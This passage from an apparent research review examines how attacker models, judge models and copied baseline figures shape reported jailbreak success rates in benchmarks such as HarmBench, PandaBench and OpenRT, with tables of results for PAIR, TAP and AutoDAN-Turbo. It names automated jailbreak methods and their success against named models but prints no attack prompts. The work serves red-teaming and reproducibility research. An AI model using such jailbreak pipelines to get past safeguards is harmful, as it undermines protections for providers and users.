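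Prompts written for one model usually do worse on another, so the better judge is a likely reason for the gap. It can't be the only reason, because the direct search did better against Gemini Pro and all three Claude models. Targeting GPT-4 during the search probably also helped against a close relative of GPT-4.

Newer toolkits use one attacker model across their attack methods. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built PandaGuard, the toolkit behind PandaBench, and used Llama-3.1-8B to write the prompts for all its attack methods and to run the defences that need a model. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit with 37 attack methods that uses DeepSeek-V3.2 for all writing, rewriting and planning of text prompts.

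| Benchmark or toolkit | Default attacker or mutator | Default judge |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 2024 | Mixtral 8x7B, where the original was hosted | Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned |
| JailbreakBench, 2024 | None; it stores finished prompts | Llama-3-70B |
| PandaGuard, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B | Several available; the sample configuration uses GPT-4o |
| OpenRT, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
| Jailbreak Foundry, 2026 | Not named in the conference slides | GPT-4o |

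All the named attackers are open-weight models, but the judges shifted from open models in 2024 to OpenAI's hosted models in 2026. Mazeika and colleagues had warned against using hosted models as judges because they "can change under the hood without warning" and may disappear within a year. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by logging the target's replies so that another judge can score them later.

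A benchmark's requests don't always come with its judge. The revised PAIR, for instance, used JailbreakBench's requests but scored the replies with Llama Guard.

The pipelines in PandaBench share an attacker, so none can win by having a better one. Shen and colleagues say this ensures that differences in results come solely from the design of the methods, but a small attacker may hold some pipelines back more than others, as when Crescendo lost its advantage without GPT-4. The three methods with the highest average success rates in PandaBench were a random search, a fixed template and a simple rewriting method. None of these has to follow a long conversation, so the ranking might change with a stronger attacker.

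OpenRT shows that using the same attacker doesn't guarantee the same ranking as in the original papers. Liu and colleagues reported average attack success rates of 56.4% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 22.8% for PAIR, but OpenRT's published results for ten multimodal targets average about 13% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 67% for PAIR.

AutoDAN-Turbo scored 83.5% against Mistral Large 3 but 3% or less against seven of the other targets. Newer targets might explain a general fall in scores, but a result this uneven suggests a problem in the implementation or in how the strategy library was built, rather than a poor attacker. A later paper that cites OpenRT for "AutoDAN-Turbo" will be citing this version.

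In their slides, Fang and colleagues describe the success rate as a function of the dataset, target model, judge and protocol, and they fix all four in Jailbreak Foundry's standard comparison. They don't list the attacker model, so readers have to treat it as part of the protocol. It should be listed separately for attacks such as PAIR and TAP.

### Baseline figures copied from HarmBench

The toolkit's default models also affect results reported by researchers who never ran it, because researchers copy baseline figures. When Liu and colleagues compared AutoDAN-Turbo with all the attacks in HarmBench, their 58 figures for PAIR and TAP on 29 targets were identical to those of Mazeika and colleagues. They almost certainly copied the figures, because separate runs would not agree so closely.

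The copied figures come from HarmBench's versions of PAIR and TAP, without the original GPT-4 judge, and with replies of 512 tokens. AutoDAN-Turbo used Gemma as its judge and allowed up to 4,096 tokens. Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR and TAP themselves, with the same number of iterations as AutoDAN-Turbo. Five targets appear in both comparisons:

| Target | PAIR, HarmBench figure | PAIR, new run | TAP, HarmBench figure | TAP, new run |
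|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 9.3% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 15.0% | 18.4% | 14.2% | 15.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 14.5% | 6.9% | 13.3% | 8.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 35.1% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33.0% | 31.6% | 36.4% | 35.8% |

AutoDAN-Turbo beat both baselines on all five targets with either set of figures, but the size of its lead is less certain. Against Gemini Pro, where it scored 66.3%, it led TAP by 27.5 points using the copied figure and by only 8.9 using the new one. A reader who saw only the copied figure would attribute all 27.5 points to the pipeline.

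Copying a published result takes little effort and avoids the errors of a poor reimplementation. But the copied figure is usually labeled with the pipeline's name and not the names of the models it used. RainbowPlus later copied AutoDAN-Turbo's own results as baselines.

### Dependence through data

A pipeline's results can also depend on models outside it, such as those that helped write the test requests or produced the text the attacker or judge learned from. An experiment that runs only hosted models may therefore still depend on open weights, and vice versa.

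Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on a second set of requests that they wrote with WizardVicuna30B-Uncensored, an open model tuned to avoid refusals. TAP's results on that set therefore depend on an open model even when the target and the evaluator are both GPT-4. People can write such requests by hand, so an uncensored model was convenient but not necessary. Mazeika and colleagues wrote theirs by hand for HarmBench, although they first had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies as a guide.

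Vicuna, the open model that PAIR first used as its attacker, itself depends on hosted models, because LMSYS tuned it on people's conversations with ChatGPT. PAIR therefore attacked OpenAI's models with a model trained partly on their output. It is unknown whether this training helped, since none of the experiments compares Vicuna with a similar model trained on other conversations.

The two best-known local judges also depend on hosted models for their training data. GPTFUZZER's judge is a RoBERTa model trained on ChatGPT replies that people labelled. Because the replies are in ChatGPT's style, the judge may be less accurate when it scores another target.

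The labels used to train HarmBench's Llama 2 classifier came from GPT-4, a hosted model. In each of 15 rounds, Mazeika and colleagues collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies from a mixture of chat models and had GPT-4 judge them. They added the cases where the classifier disagreed with GPT-4 to its training data, then trained it again from the original weights. In total, GPT-4 judged between 150,000 and 225,000 replies. The finished classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of a validation set, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions.

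A classifier trained using GPT-4 harms reproducibility less than a hosted judge does, because it will keep giving the same verdicts after OpenAI withdraws the GPT-4 snapshot used to train it. But nobody could then retrain it in the same way, and any systematic mistakes it learned from GPT-4 will persist in every study that uses it. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rates, with open-weight models as attacker, in-loop judge and HarmBench scorer, still depend partly on what GPT-4 classified as harmful in 2023.

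### Whether hosted models would have served as well

The evidence largely supports the view that researchers would have learned much the same if they had used hosted models instead of open-weight ones as attackers and mutators. A hosted model writes the prompts in five of the 13 rows in the first table, and the best hosted attackers roughly matched or beat the open ones in JailTrickBench and AutoDAN-Turbo.

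These examples are not a random sample, however. A team whose hosted attacker refuses the task, or whose provider closes its account, will probably switch models and may never report the failed attempt. Hosted models therefore accept the role less reliably than published pipelines suggest, though how much less is hard to estimate. Monteuuis and colleagues found that providers' terms of use are another obstacle to using hosted models.

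Researchers can run jailbreak experiments with a closed model as the judge, but repeating them reliably requires a judge with open weights. Chao and colleagues chose a judge that was less accurate than GPT-4 so that other researchers could keep a copy of it.

Hosted models cannot replace open weights in research that needs to look inside a model or change it. In HarmBench, 156 results required the target's parameters or probabilities, so using a hosted attacker would not have removed the need for open-weight targets. Mazeika and colleagues also needed open weights to test their own defence, which trains a model against GCG as the attack keeps adapting. They applied it to Mistral 7B, and GCG's success rate on all text requests was 5.5%, compared with 69.5% for Zephyr, a model built from the same base without the defence. PAIR's success rate was 48.0% with the defence and 58.8% for Zephyr.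 Without open weights, only the provider could have found out that the defence works much better against GCG than against PAIR.

### What outsiders could check if only hosted models existed

HarmBench gives a rough idea of how much evidence would remain without open weights. Of its 388 success rates on text requests, 64 are for hosted targets. Eight of those use the transfer version of GCG, which needs open weights. Reproducing the other 56 without open weights would still require a new judge, and most would also require a new attacker.

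Outsiders could still run PAIR or a fuzzing pipeline with hosted models in every role, and compare two targets fairly by testing both in the same week. They could also relabel any published replies.

Some checks need no language model. HarmBench uses a program to check for reproduced copyrighted text by comparing short fingerprints of the reply with fingerprints of the original. Fang and colleagues also audited four of their reproduced attacks by hand against eight criteria, such as the order of the steps and the search budget. The audit tests whether the code does what the paper describes, regardless of which models the code calls.

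Without open weights, it would be much harder to find out why a result had changed. Providers could update or withdraw the attacker and judge as well as the target, leaving no fixed model to use as a control. Mazeika and colleagues met a mild form of this problem when they left OpenAI's March 2023 models out of HarmBench because OpenAI did not guarantee to keep them available past June 2024.

Outsiders also could not always tell whether a model resisted an attack because of its training or because of a filter around it. The interfaces for Claude and Gemini included filters that Mazeika and colleagues could not switch off, so they could not measure how well the models resisted on their own. A low attack success rate is still useful evidence about the product, but it doesn't show whether the model would refuse if someone got past the filter, and only the provider could test that.
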